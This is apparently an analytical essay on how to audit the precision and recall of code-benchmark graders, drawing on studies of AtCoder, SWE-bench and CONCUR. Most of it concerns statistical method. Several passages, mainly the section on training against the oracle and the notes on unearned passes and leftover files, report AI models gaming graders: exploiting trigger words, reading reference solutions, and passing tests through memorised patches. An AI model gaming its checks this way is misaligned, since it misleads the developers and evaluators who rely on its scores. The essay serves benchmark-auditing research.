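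How much a failed search proves therefore depends on how often the search catches faulty programs. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, generated tests exposed 274 of 381 patches (72%) that people had labelled faulty. If 20% of accepted programs were faulty and a search caught 72% of those, about 6.6% of the programs that survived it would still be faulty. Wu and colleagues report that two test generators together exposed only 51 of the patches in the 2018 study by Le and colleagues, in which developers rejected 152 patches. If a search caught one third of the faulty programs, and 20% were again faulty to begin with, about 14% of the survivors would be faulty.

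### 20,375 accepted submissions

Xie and colleagues carried out their search of AtCoder's accepted submissions in four steps:

1. They chose 106 problems with only one right output for each input and took the first 200 accepted C++ submissions to each, or all of them if there were fewer. This gave 20,375 programs.
2. For each problem, they gave a coding agent the problem statement and one human solution, and asked for up to 50 inputs that would expose wrong programs. The agent had no access to the submissions or to AtCoder's tests.
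3. They ran eight accepted human solutions on each input and took the majority's output as the right one. A submission failed if it gave a different output or crashed.
4. They checked that each failing input was legal, using a small program that a language model had written from the problem statement alone. Before relying on this program, they made sure that it accepted all of AtCoder's own inputs and rejected an empty one.

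The main results come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. Its inputs exposed 746 submissions that AtCoder's tests had not caught giving a wrong answer or crashing. The researchers then removed the doubtful cases:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 746 |
| AtCoder's tests, when rerun, stopped the program for being too slow | 10 | 736 |
| The failure did not repeat | 7 | 729 |
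| The expected output was wrong | 125 | 604 |
| The outputs differed only by rounding | 15 | 589 |

The 125 wrong expected outputs show how easily an executable counterexample can be wrong. Of these, 123 came from one problem, where most of the 200 sampled submissions contradicted the output of the eight reference solutions. Without the majority vote of the submissions, about a sixth of the repeatable failures would have been false. On another problem, a language model wrote a solver based on the same misreading of the statement as the faulty submissions, and the researchers needed a brute-force calculation to show that both were wrong.

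Of the 589 verified faults, 545 are wrong answers and 44 are crashes. Xie and colleagues also ran four other agents, based on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Each of the five found between 514 and 597 faulty submissions, and together they found 906. The legality check excluded another 1,094 submissions that failed only on illegal inputs. Counting those as faulty would have more than doubled the total.

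### Why 2.9% is a floor

The 589 faults Codex found are 2.9% of the 20,375 submissions. With all five agents, the share rises to 4.4% of the same submissions, because the other four together found 317 faults that Codex missed. Nobody knows how many faults all five missed.

A known catch rate may not correct for missed faults, because the rate can be lower on the programs being audited. Xie and colleagues also tested the agents on 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected, and Codex's inputs caught 93% of them. If Codex had caught 93% of the faulty accepted submissions too, there would be only about 633 of them. But the other agents' findings show that it caught at most 589 of 906, or 65%. AtCoder's tests had already removed the programs with easy faults, so the ones left were harder to expose. Auditors who measure a catch rate on planted or previously known faults should expect the same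 problem.

The capture-recapture calculation gives a better guess. Together, the other four agents found 776 faulty submissions, and Codex found 459 (59%) of these. If Codex found the same share of all faulty submissions, the total would be about 1,000, or 4.9% of the sample. This is probably still too low, because the agents, like human reviewers, tend to miss the same faults.

The count also excludes some faulty programs. Xie and colleagues don't count programs that are only too slow, and they didn't look for legal inputs to replace the illegal ones that 1,094 submissions had failed on. The sample covers only 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to these problems.

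An author checked 203 of the 906 findings by hand and upheld all of them, including the one that an earlier automated check had failed to confirm. This puts an upper bound of about 1.9% on the share of false findings, or 17 of the 906. The check makes the lower bound more trustworthy but can't raise it, because the author read only programs that an agent had already flagged.

To turn the floor into an estimate, reviewers could read a random sample of the other 19,469 submissions. If they read 300 and found 3 faulty, that would suggest about 195 more faulty submissions and a total share of 5.4% (4.8% to 7.2%, allowing for the small sample). Even this figure might be low, because reviewers could easily overlook the same rare cases as the agents.

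### PatchDiff: one reference and an incomplete specification

Ordinary software projects rarely have eight independent solutions to the same task. Each task in SWE-bench Verified has only one, the developers' own fix, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which a model's patch behaves differently from that fix.

PatchDiff first finds functions that the patches affect and that the developers' tests call directly. It then gives GPT-4o mini both patches, the surrounding code and examples of how the tests reach those functions, and asks it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times under both patches and keeps it only if it passes every time under one and fails at least once under the other. This removes most tests that fail at random.

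Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches from three coding tools. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues therefore first ran all the project's tests, and 68 patches failed at least one. They then applied PatchDiff to all 877 patches and found different behaviour in 260 (29.6%), including 215 that the full set of tests had not exposed.

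The results depended heavily on the search tool. Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the patches. Neither found a difference in any patch, while PatchDiff found differences in 56 of them. Pynguin and CoverUp often failed to produce any working tests, which an auditor could have mistaken for a clean result.

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is not necessarily wrong. Of the 77 such patches that the first author examined by hand, 22 were judged wrong, four were judged correct, and 51 stayed undecided even after discussion with a colleague. Two of the four judged correct differed only because the developers' fix contained an unrelated change, and the other two because PatchDiff had used an illegal input. Half of the 22 judged wrong had passed every test the developers had written.

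The estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong assumes that the rate of 22 in 77 holds for all 260, which would make about 74 of them wrong. It also includes 23 patches that failed the developers' tests but in which PatchDiff found no difference. If the undecided patches were all wrong too, the share would be about 31%. Neither figure includes faults that the tests and PatchDiff both missed.

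AtCoder problems usually specify the right output for every legal input, so nearly every difference that survived Xie and colleagues' checks was a fault. Many of the differences PatchDiff found, by contrast, stayed undecided because bug reports often don't specify the right behaviour.

### AI judges that read patches

An AI judge can read a patch against the request, as a person would, and also write and run its own tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models in this role. Each model judged the same 90 patches to the web framework Django, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used a stronger set of tests and checked every label, and classed 55 of the patches as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could work in the full project but had no internet access.

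| Model, at high effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Sonnet | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Haiku | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |

At low effort, the models accepted between 36 and 43 of the wrong patches. Suppose Opus at high effort audited 1,000 accepted patches and 167 of them were wrong, about the share that the stronger tests reject for Django. It would catch about 91 of the wrong patches and also reject about 48 correct ones. The reported precision would be 86%, close to the true 83%, but about a third of the rejections would be mistaken.

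These figures may understate the models' ability. Another AI judge concluded that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checked. All three models did best on the patches where the issue clearly required that behaviour, but there were only six such patches. Shen and colleagues recommend that a person redo this classification.

AI judges can also share sources of error that people don't have. Given only the text of each issue, Opus reproduced 67% of the official fixes' changed lines that weren't already in the issue, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. Where memory of the official fix seemed decisive, it accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches, compared with 54 of 117 elsewhere, though harder patches might account for some of the difference. Asking the same model again doesn't help much. When Shen and colleagues repeated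 20 of the Opus reviews, every verdict stayed the same.

The catch rate also depends on which agent wrote the code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three AI judges assessed patches from 35 versions of a coding agent with success rates from 20% to 78%. The judges accepted more of the failed patches when a more capable version had written them. An auditor who measured an AI judge's catch rate on a weak model's patches and used it to correct the precision estimate for a strong model's patches would therefore overestimate precision.

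### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports a large comparison between AI auditors and people. It examines the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro rather than the programs the benchmark's tests had accepted, but it is relevant to grader precision because a test that barely checks the requested feature will accept faulty programs.

An automated filter went through the 731 public tasks, looking at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these 286 in two ways:

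- Agents based on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run tests and inspect the project's files. A researcher read their summaries, made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis, and escalated disagreements. They found 249 broken tasks.

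The engineers' procedure hid the analysis but probably not the fact that every task had been flagged, so the blinding was only partial. It's also unclear how the engineers classified the other 37 tasks, because OpenAI writes that "not broken" was never the most common label for a flagged task.

The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agent-led review in 74% of the cases where the review assigned a task to a category. The gap was biggest on tests that check too little, so the agents did worst on the kind of problem that lowers an oracle's precision. The engineers chose such tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent-led review.

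The filter may have had the same weakness, since it relied partly on models' failures and lenient tests don't cause any. The LessWrong post supports this suspicion. Its author used Claude to audit 100 random tasks and describes lenient tests as the most common issue. One task, for example, asks for a way to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so a program that still required one would pass. Such tasks could easily be among the 445 that the filter did not flag and OpenAI did not review further.

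### How researchers checked an AI auditor

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit. It is an AI agent that reads a task's instructions, tests and reference solution, and rates any problem it finds as minor or major. To validate it, the researchers measured how many known problems it found and how many of its reported problems were real:

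| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed | Found 14 of 21 |
| Problems that other researchers had listed in ScienceAgentBench | Found 10 of 12 |
| Problems that the same researchers had listed in BixBench | Found 15 of 24 |
| Major problems it reported in 12 benchmarks | 73% of 56 real |
| Minor problems it reported in the same benchmarks | 63% of 30 real |
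| Major problems it reported in SWE-bench Verified | 92% of 25 real |

These figures use a strict standard, under which the agent had to identify the problem itself and not just something related to it. (An appendix gives the number of major problems in the fourth row as 54 instead of 56.)

The comparison with Terminal-Bench 2 is the most convincing, because the maintainers made their fixes without knowing what the agent would find. The agent missed some of the problems they fixed, including leftover files that let a model cheat. However, the maintainers fixed only problems they had noticed, and the AtCoder study showed that a catch rate measured on known faults can greatly overstate the rate for unknown ones.

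The hand reviews, by contrast, show how often the agent's reports are right, but the reviewers read only those reports, so they could not find problems the agent had missed. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues don't mention any blinding. They note that their list of major problems includes two tasks OpenAI had singled out when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, but two examples are too few to establish what share of problems the agent catches.

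The 92% comes from audits in which the agent also had records of models' attempts and their test results. Across several benchmarks, audits without those records found, on average, only 53% of the major problems reported by audits that had them.

The agent audited the same 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks as OpenAI, but without the records. It reported major problems in 85 tasks and minor ones in 142, while OpenAI reported 200 and 249. The agent may have missed problems or used a stricter definition of "major". Comparing the results task by task, with a person settling disagreements, would help distinguish these explanations.

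### Which faults each method finds

Generated inputs are good at exposing mistakes in unusual cases, which a reviewer reading hundreds of lines can easily miss. Among the 589 AtCoder faults, 97 involved a missing special case, 64 a count that was off by one and 62 a number too large for its storage. These labels are rough, since a language model assigned them and a second one agreed with only 43% of a sample.

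People do better when no input would reveal the fault, as with the unconnected threads in CONCUR and the `LOG_WARNING` patch. They also do better when deciding whether something is a fault requires knowing what the task is for.

In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, human labels and generated tests covered the same 638 repair patches, so the two methods can be compared directly. The tests missed 107 of the patches that people had called faulty, but they also exposed ten faulty patches that people had called correct.

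An AI judge's verdict is less reliable than a proven failure, and AI judges don't yet seem to match careful engineers at spotting lenient tests. But they are cheap enough to run on every accepted program, not just a sample. A review by Opus at high effort cost Shen and colleagues about $0.12, and Auto Benchmark Audit costs about $0.60 per task.

A sensible audit would use the methods in this order:

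1. Run all existing tests and several automated searches on every accepted program. If a program fails on a legal input and the expected output is right, count it as faulty. Have people check a sample of these failures.
2. Let an AI judge sort the remaining programs into suspicious and unsuspicious ones, without treating its objections as verdicts.
3. Have people read a random sample from each group, with a larger share from the suspicious one, and weight the results.
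4. When a reviewer rejects a program, try to write a test that shows the fault. If this works, add the test to the benchmark. If the requirement can't be tested, keep the verdict and record which requirement the program breaks.

### A comparison on one random sample

None of these studies shows which method finds the most faults, because each started from a different set of programs or tasks. OpenAI compared agents with engineers only on flagged tasks, and Shen and colleagues chose their patches based on the results of the stronger tests.

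A fair comparison would start with a random sample of about 300 accepted programs from one benchmark. Pairs of reviewers, a group of test-writing agents and several AI judges would each examine all 300 without seeing the others' results. The researchers would record the time and money each method took.

A separate panel would then decide which programs were really faulty. It would have more time and all the evidence, but would not be told which method had raised an objection. It would examine all 300 programs, including those that no method had rejected. The panel should include people who know the tasks well, and it should be able to mark a program as undecided.

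If nearly every confirmed fault had a failing input, there would be little reason to pay people to read the programs on that benchmark. If a large share of the faults were found only by human readers, a count of failing programs would be a poor substitute for an audit. The result would probably differ between a contest site, where the problem statement defines the correct output, and a project like Django, so researchers should repeat the comparison on both.

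With a precision of 85%, the sample would contain about 45 faulty programs. That is enough to tell a method that catches 80% of them from one that catches 50%, but probably not from one that catches 65%.

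## What a precision figure says about benchmark scores

Huang and colleagues mostly call CONCUR's 92.2% precision, but in one place they call it recall. The difference matters when working out a model's true success rate, which depends on both the faulty programs the oracle accepted and the correct ones it rejected.

### Recall and the 1,816 rejected programs

CONCUR's oracle accepted 829 of the 2,645 first attempts and rejected the other 1,816. With a precision of 92.2%, about 764 of the accepted programs are correct. To get the recall, the researchers would have to divide 764 by the number of all correct programs, including any that the oracle rejected. They inspected 23 rejected programs that used only one thread, but they didn't check a representative sample of the rejections, so they can't know that number:

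| Share of rejected programs that are correct | Correct programs rejected | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 182 | 81% |
| 20% | 363 | 68% |

The audit would have given the same 92.2% in every row.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Judging by the published error counts, about two thirds of the rejected programs did not compile, and few of those can have been correct. Most wrong rejections should be among the 600 or so programs that compiled and then failed the model checker, and well over half of these would have to be correct for recall to be as low as 68%. (The counts are only a rough guide, since they include 123 compilation errors for a model that wrote 115 programs.)

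### Verification bias

Medical researchers often have the same gap in their data. Doctors mostly offer biopsies to patients with abnormal scans, so they rarely find out how many patients with normal scans were ill. The resulting distortion is called verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

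| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

An abnormal scan corresponds to an accepted program, and a patient with cancer to a correct one. The test's sensitivity, the share of cancers that the scan detects, corresponds to recall. Among patients who had a biopsy, the sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers with an abnormal scan and 50 with a normal one, so the sensitivity for all patients is about 57%.

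Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. The same weighting raised the recall estimate from an unweighted 91.8% to 94.2% in the audit of patches for code that failed to compile.

An audit can leave out every rejected program and still estimate precision properly. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that predictive values stay unbiased if the decision to check a patient depends only on the test result. The positive predictive value is the medical counterpart of precision. The audit would go wrong if the reviewers also skipped, say, the longest accepted programs.

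The correction can't be used to estimate CONCUR's recall, because the 23 rejections that the researchers inspected all had the same type of error and can't represent the other rejections. Calculating recall from only the 115 audited programs, as in the uncorrected medical calculation, would give 106 out of 106, or 100%.

### Auditing the rejections

To estimate recall, reviewers have to read a random sample of the rejected programs. Suppose they had read 60 of the 1,816 and found 3 that were correct. Each sampled program represents about 30 rejected ones, so the oracle would have rejected about 91 correct programs, and recall would be 89%. Using the Wilson interval for 3 out of 60, recall could be anywhere from 75% to 96%, even if precision is exactly 92.2%.

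When wrong rejections are rare, a single case can change estimates like this a lot. In their cancer example, Cronin and Vickers find that one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also discuss a published study that reported 100% sensitivity for a cervical cancer test. One missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

A stratified sample would help. The reviewers could read a few of the programs that did not compile and many more of those the model checker rejected, then weight the results. Rejections may be quicker to review than acceptances, because the tool's report gives reviewers a specific error to check. If the tool reports a deadlock, for example, they can check whether the threads are really stuck or only idle.

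*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited only rejections. It drew 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, all by computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate websites and desktop software. Two language models judged every attempt, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models differed.

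They found that 23 of the failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, for example by listing the right books, but the check didn't accept the result. The other seven tasks were broken. One required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Only the 16 (10.7% of the failure verdicts) were correct attempts wrongly rejected. The broken tasks should be excluded from the success rate.

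The rate also varied between benchmarks, from none of 24 attempts on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on WebArena, so it would be unwise to apply the 10.7% to CONCUR. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their sample how many recorded successes were false, whereas CONCUR's audit leaves open how many recorded failures were false.

### Correcting a pass rate

Every correct program was either accepted or rejected, so

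true success rate = pass rate × precision + (1 − pass rate) × w

where w is the share of rejected programs that are correct. In the opening example of 1,000 programs, the oracle accepted 30% with a precision of 80%, and 160 of the 700 rejected programs were correct. The formula gives 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 160/700, or 40%, which is the true share.

GPT-5's pass rate on CONCUR is 77.4%. If the oracle's precision on GPT-5's programs was 92.2% and it rejected no correct ones, the true success rate is 71.3%. If a fifth of the 26 rejected programs were in fact correct, the rate is 75.9%. If about 27% of them, or 7, were correct, the two kinds of error cancel out and the published score is right, so the audit alone can't establish that the score is too high.

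Huang and colleagues count termination errors, in which the model checker breaks down, as failures, but they acknowledge that these errors "may be inconclusive". Four of GPT-5's programs were rejected because of such errors. If all four were correct, the estimate would be 74.8%.

Corrected scores in other papers often leave out the rejections as well. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent listed what the prompt required and wrote tests for anything the attempt seemed to get wrong. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the attempt failed it, and a second AI agent agreed that the prompt required the behaviour being tested.

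This refuted 1,545 of the attempts, or 34.4%, so the researchers lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Their calculation sets w to zero, which can make the result too low, and counts every attempt they failed to refute as correct, which can make it too high. Without more information, 33.2% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true rate.

The 34.4% also depends heavily on one benchmark, DeepSWE, which supplied 2,848 of the passing attempts. The refuted share was 43.5% there and 18.6% on the other four benchmarks combined. Another version of the method saved work by reusing each failing test on every attempt at the same task. On the three benchmarks where the researchers tried both versions, this one refuted 64% of the passing attempts and the original refuted 43%. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague prompts, so even with executable tests, the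 precision figure depended a lot on how strictly someone read the task.

### Rankings

Suppose that researchers apply one precision, p, and one value of w to every model. The corrected rate for a model with pass rate r is

rp + (1 − r)w = w + r(p − w)

As long as p is larger than w, a pooled correction can narrow the gaps between models but can't change their order. The order changes only if the oracle's error rates differ between models, which a pooled precision doesn't measure.

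CONCUR's audit is too small to estimate the grader's precision for each model, because it sampled an average of only five programs per model. Even if the reviewers confirmed all five for some model, the grader's precision on that model's programs could still be as low as 55% (the one-sided 95% limit, or 0.05^(1/5)).

Small differences in the grader's precision from model to model can change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 had 78 programs accepted and Gemini 3 Pro had 76. If the grader's precision were 90% for Claude and 95% for Gemini, about 70 and 72 of those programs would be correct, and Gemini would be ahead.

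Distinguishing a precision of 90% from one of 95% normally requires reading about 430 programs from each model. But a published ranking concerns a fixed set of programs, so reviewers could read all 154 that the oracle accepted from these two models, only a third more than the 115 they read for the whole benchmark.

Wrong rejections can change the ranking too. Claude Opus 4.1 has 15 termination errors and GPT-5 has 4. If all of those programs were correct, both models would have 93 passes, and GPT-5 would lose its lead of 11. This is an extreme assumption, but someone could test it by reading the 19 programs.

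There is also evidence that real rankings change. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading systems. The new tests rejected 19.8% of them, but not evenly:

| System | Original score | With stronger tests | Share of accepted patches that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 79% |
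| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 84% |

The first-placed system dropped to fifth and the runner-up took its place. One task contributed 25 of the rejected patches. It asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, and the developers' fix converts the password to text:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # developers' fix
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # rejected patches
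```

The original test used only a text password, so both versions passed. The new test also tries passwords that are not text, such as numbers. It is debatable whether the original request required handling such passwords, and a ruling either way affects every system that made the same choice.

The new tests could therefore have caused part of the reordering. Yao and colleagues argue that tests made this way can penalise choices the prompt leaves open, and when they audited three other benchmarks, they agreed with only about half of the rejections. The leading systems also have similar scores, so small changes easily alter their ranks.

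*UTBoost* (2025) gives a simpler example from an earlier version of the leaderboard. Amazon's agent led with 275 of 500 tasks (55%), and an agent called devlo had 271 (54.2%). Stronger tests exposed seven faulty patches from Amazon's agent and three from devlo, leaving each with 268.

### A different model, a different precision

Precision is not a fixed property of an oracle. Suppose an oracle accepts every correct program and a tenth of the faulty ones, whichever model wrote them. For every 100 programs, it gives these results:

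| Correct programs | Faulty programs accepted | Pass rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 5 | 55% | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | 19% | 53% |

The weak model writes more faulty programs, so it has more chances to get one past the oracle, and it has fewer correct programs to outnumber them. Its pass rate is almost double its true success rate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula:

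precision = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of the model's programs that are correct, τ is the share of correct programs that the oracle accepts, and f is the share of faulty ones that it accepts.

Doctors have the same difficulty with predictive values, which depend on how common a disease is. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns against taking a predictive value from patients who had surgery and applying it to people at their first assessment.

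The formula also gives reason to doubt the 71.3% for GPT-5. If CONCUR's oracle never rejects a correct program and accepts the same share of every model's faulty ones, that share must be about 3.5% to produce the estimated 65 false accepts overall. GPT-5 would then have about one false accept among its 89 accepted programs, giving a precision of 99% and a true success rate of 76.6%. But Mistral 7B would have four false accepts, although the oracle accepted only three of its programs. Weak models often write code that doesn't compile, so the oracle probably rejects a larger share of their faulty programs.

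Other evidence suggests that f rises with the strength of the model. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, checked programs that had passed the original HumanEval tests against a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were faulty. Iyengar reports that false-positive rates rise with the model's ability, but those rates are a share of faulty programs, not of accepted ones. Both findings can hold because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to detect.

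Both findings can easily be true. If an oracle accepted 20% of the faulty programs from a model that is right 80% of the time, and only 5% of those from a model that is right 10% of the time, its precision would be 95% for the first model and 69% for the second.

Newer models can also find ways to pass that older ones missed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts for unearned passes, many of which involved access to the reference solution. The share of unearned passes often, but not always, rose from one generation of a model to the next. An oracle's precision measured on last year's models may therefore not hold for newer ones.

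Published estimates of precision on SWE-bench Verified vary with the models and methods used. The PatchDiff paper estimated that 11% of accepted patches from three older tools were wrong, Yu and colleagues rejected 19.8% of those from 30 leading systems, and Yao and colleagues refuted 7.6% of those from GPT-5.6. Because the methods differed as well as the models, these figures don't show that GPT-5.6 is more reliable. A precision figure for the benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing which models were audited and what standard their patches were held to.

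### Repeated attempts

A low precision matters more when a model gets several attempts at each problem, or up to a million as in the AlphaCode audit. Take the model that is right 10% of the time, with the oracle that accepts every correct program and a tenth of the faulty ones. A user who submits one of the accepted programs at random gets these results:

| Attempts per problem | Problems with an accepted program | Problems where the submitted program is correct |
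|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 25% |
| 10 | 88% | 46% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 52.5% |

Iyengar derives the formula for the right-hand column, precision × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where s is the chance that an attempt passes. As k grows, the pass@k score approaches 100%, but the share of correct submissions cannot exceed the precision, which is 53% here.

Real problems vary in difficulty, so the gains from extra attempts usually come more slowly. In Iyengar's example from mathematics, a small Llama model solved a typical problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce a right answer on 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On problems that need many attempts, a faulty program is also most likely to pass before a correct one does.

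Stroebl and colleagues found that some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. They also tried penalizing each faulty submission, since somebody may have to deal with the bug. The best number of attempts was then often below 10, and for a weak model it could be zero if the penalty for a faulty program exceeded the value of a correct one.

CONCUR's ranking changes when models get three attempts. GPT-4o solves 95 problems and overtakes Claude Opus 4.1 (91) and Gemini 3 Pro (85). The audit covered only first attempts, so it can't show how much of GPT-4o's gain is real.

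### Training against the oracle

Developers also use tests to train models through reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, and training makes it more likely to write programs like those that pass the tests. This includes any faulty programs that pass, so an audit done before training could overestimate the tests' precision afterwards.

Zhang tested this in July 2026 by training the same small model (1.5 billion parameters) in two ways. Both versions trained on the same 250 short Python tasks, but one was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about a hundred. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the larger set was only 0.20 points better, and Zhang could rule out an advantage of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

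The share of false accepts did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the model didn't seem to be learning to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. All three were trained for only 400 steps, though, and results might differ with larger models or longer training.

Other experiments show much worse results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty training rewards, describes a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its true success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different trigger, the opening word "Certainly", the true success rate levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

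The main danger in training against an oracle is that the model will find a mistake the oracle makes reliably. Random errors are less dangerous because they don't keep rewarding the same faulty program. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reached its optimistic conclusion with randomly altered test results, and it acknowledges that its controlled experiments don't cover "persistent verifier blind spots". An oracle with one reliable loophole may have the same precision as one that makes scattered mistakes, so researchers who train against a benchmark's oracle should list its false accepts by type and repeat the audit on the trained model's programs.

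### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of the whole benchmark.

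Even the 16.4% is only a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. But the 59.4% isn't a fair estimate for those tasks. Models keep failing tasks whose tests reject correct work, so OpenAI's selection rule concentrated such tasks in the sample. The rule would also tend to miss tasks with lenient tests, since models pass those easily.

The 82 flawed tasks fall into three groups:

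| Problem | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One task is to make a tool called pyreverse recognise Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one fault in a SymPy function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

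These flaws mostly affect w, the share of rejected programs that are correct, and an audit of accepted patches would not reveal them. The benchmark could have 100% precision and still reject every sensible solution to the pyreverse task.

The flaws survived a careful earlier review. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three people on each. OpenAI discarded a task if even one of the three reported a serious problem, a rule that removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI described the rule as probably overzealous, yet at least 82 flawed tasks got through. The later reviewers had a big advantage because they already knew where to look from 64 runs of a capable model.

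### What precision leaves out

A precision audit judges the programs and usually takes the tasks as given, whereas the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified judged the tasks. If a task is trivial or badly described, a program can still satisfy it, and a reviewer will rightly mark that program as correct. Flawed tasks can have a large effect on scores. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the tasks their auditing agent flagged as seriously flawed from five benchmarks, the models' scores changed enough to matter for their ranking.

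A precision figure also doesn't show whether a model remembered a patch from training, because a remembered patch is usually correct and reviewers will confirm it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

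OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark's tasks, and each could reproduce details of some descriptions or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from its ID number alone. Such memorization can distort a comparison between models, because a model that remembers the developers' choices will pass tests that reject other correct solutions. To detect it, researchers have to probe the models' memory or use tasks that have never been public. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less memorization, but by July it had audited that benchmark too and judged 200 of its 731 public tasks broken.

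Finally, a correct program may not be useful. METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The tasks may also be much smaller than the work a reader has in mind. CONCUR's tasks are short textbook exercises with no outside libraries and only a few threads. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.
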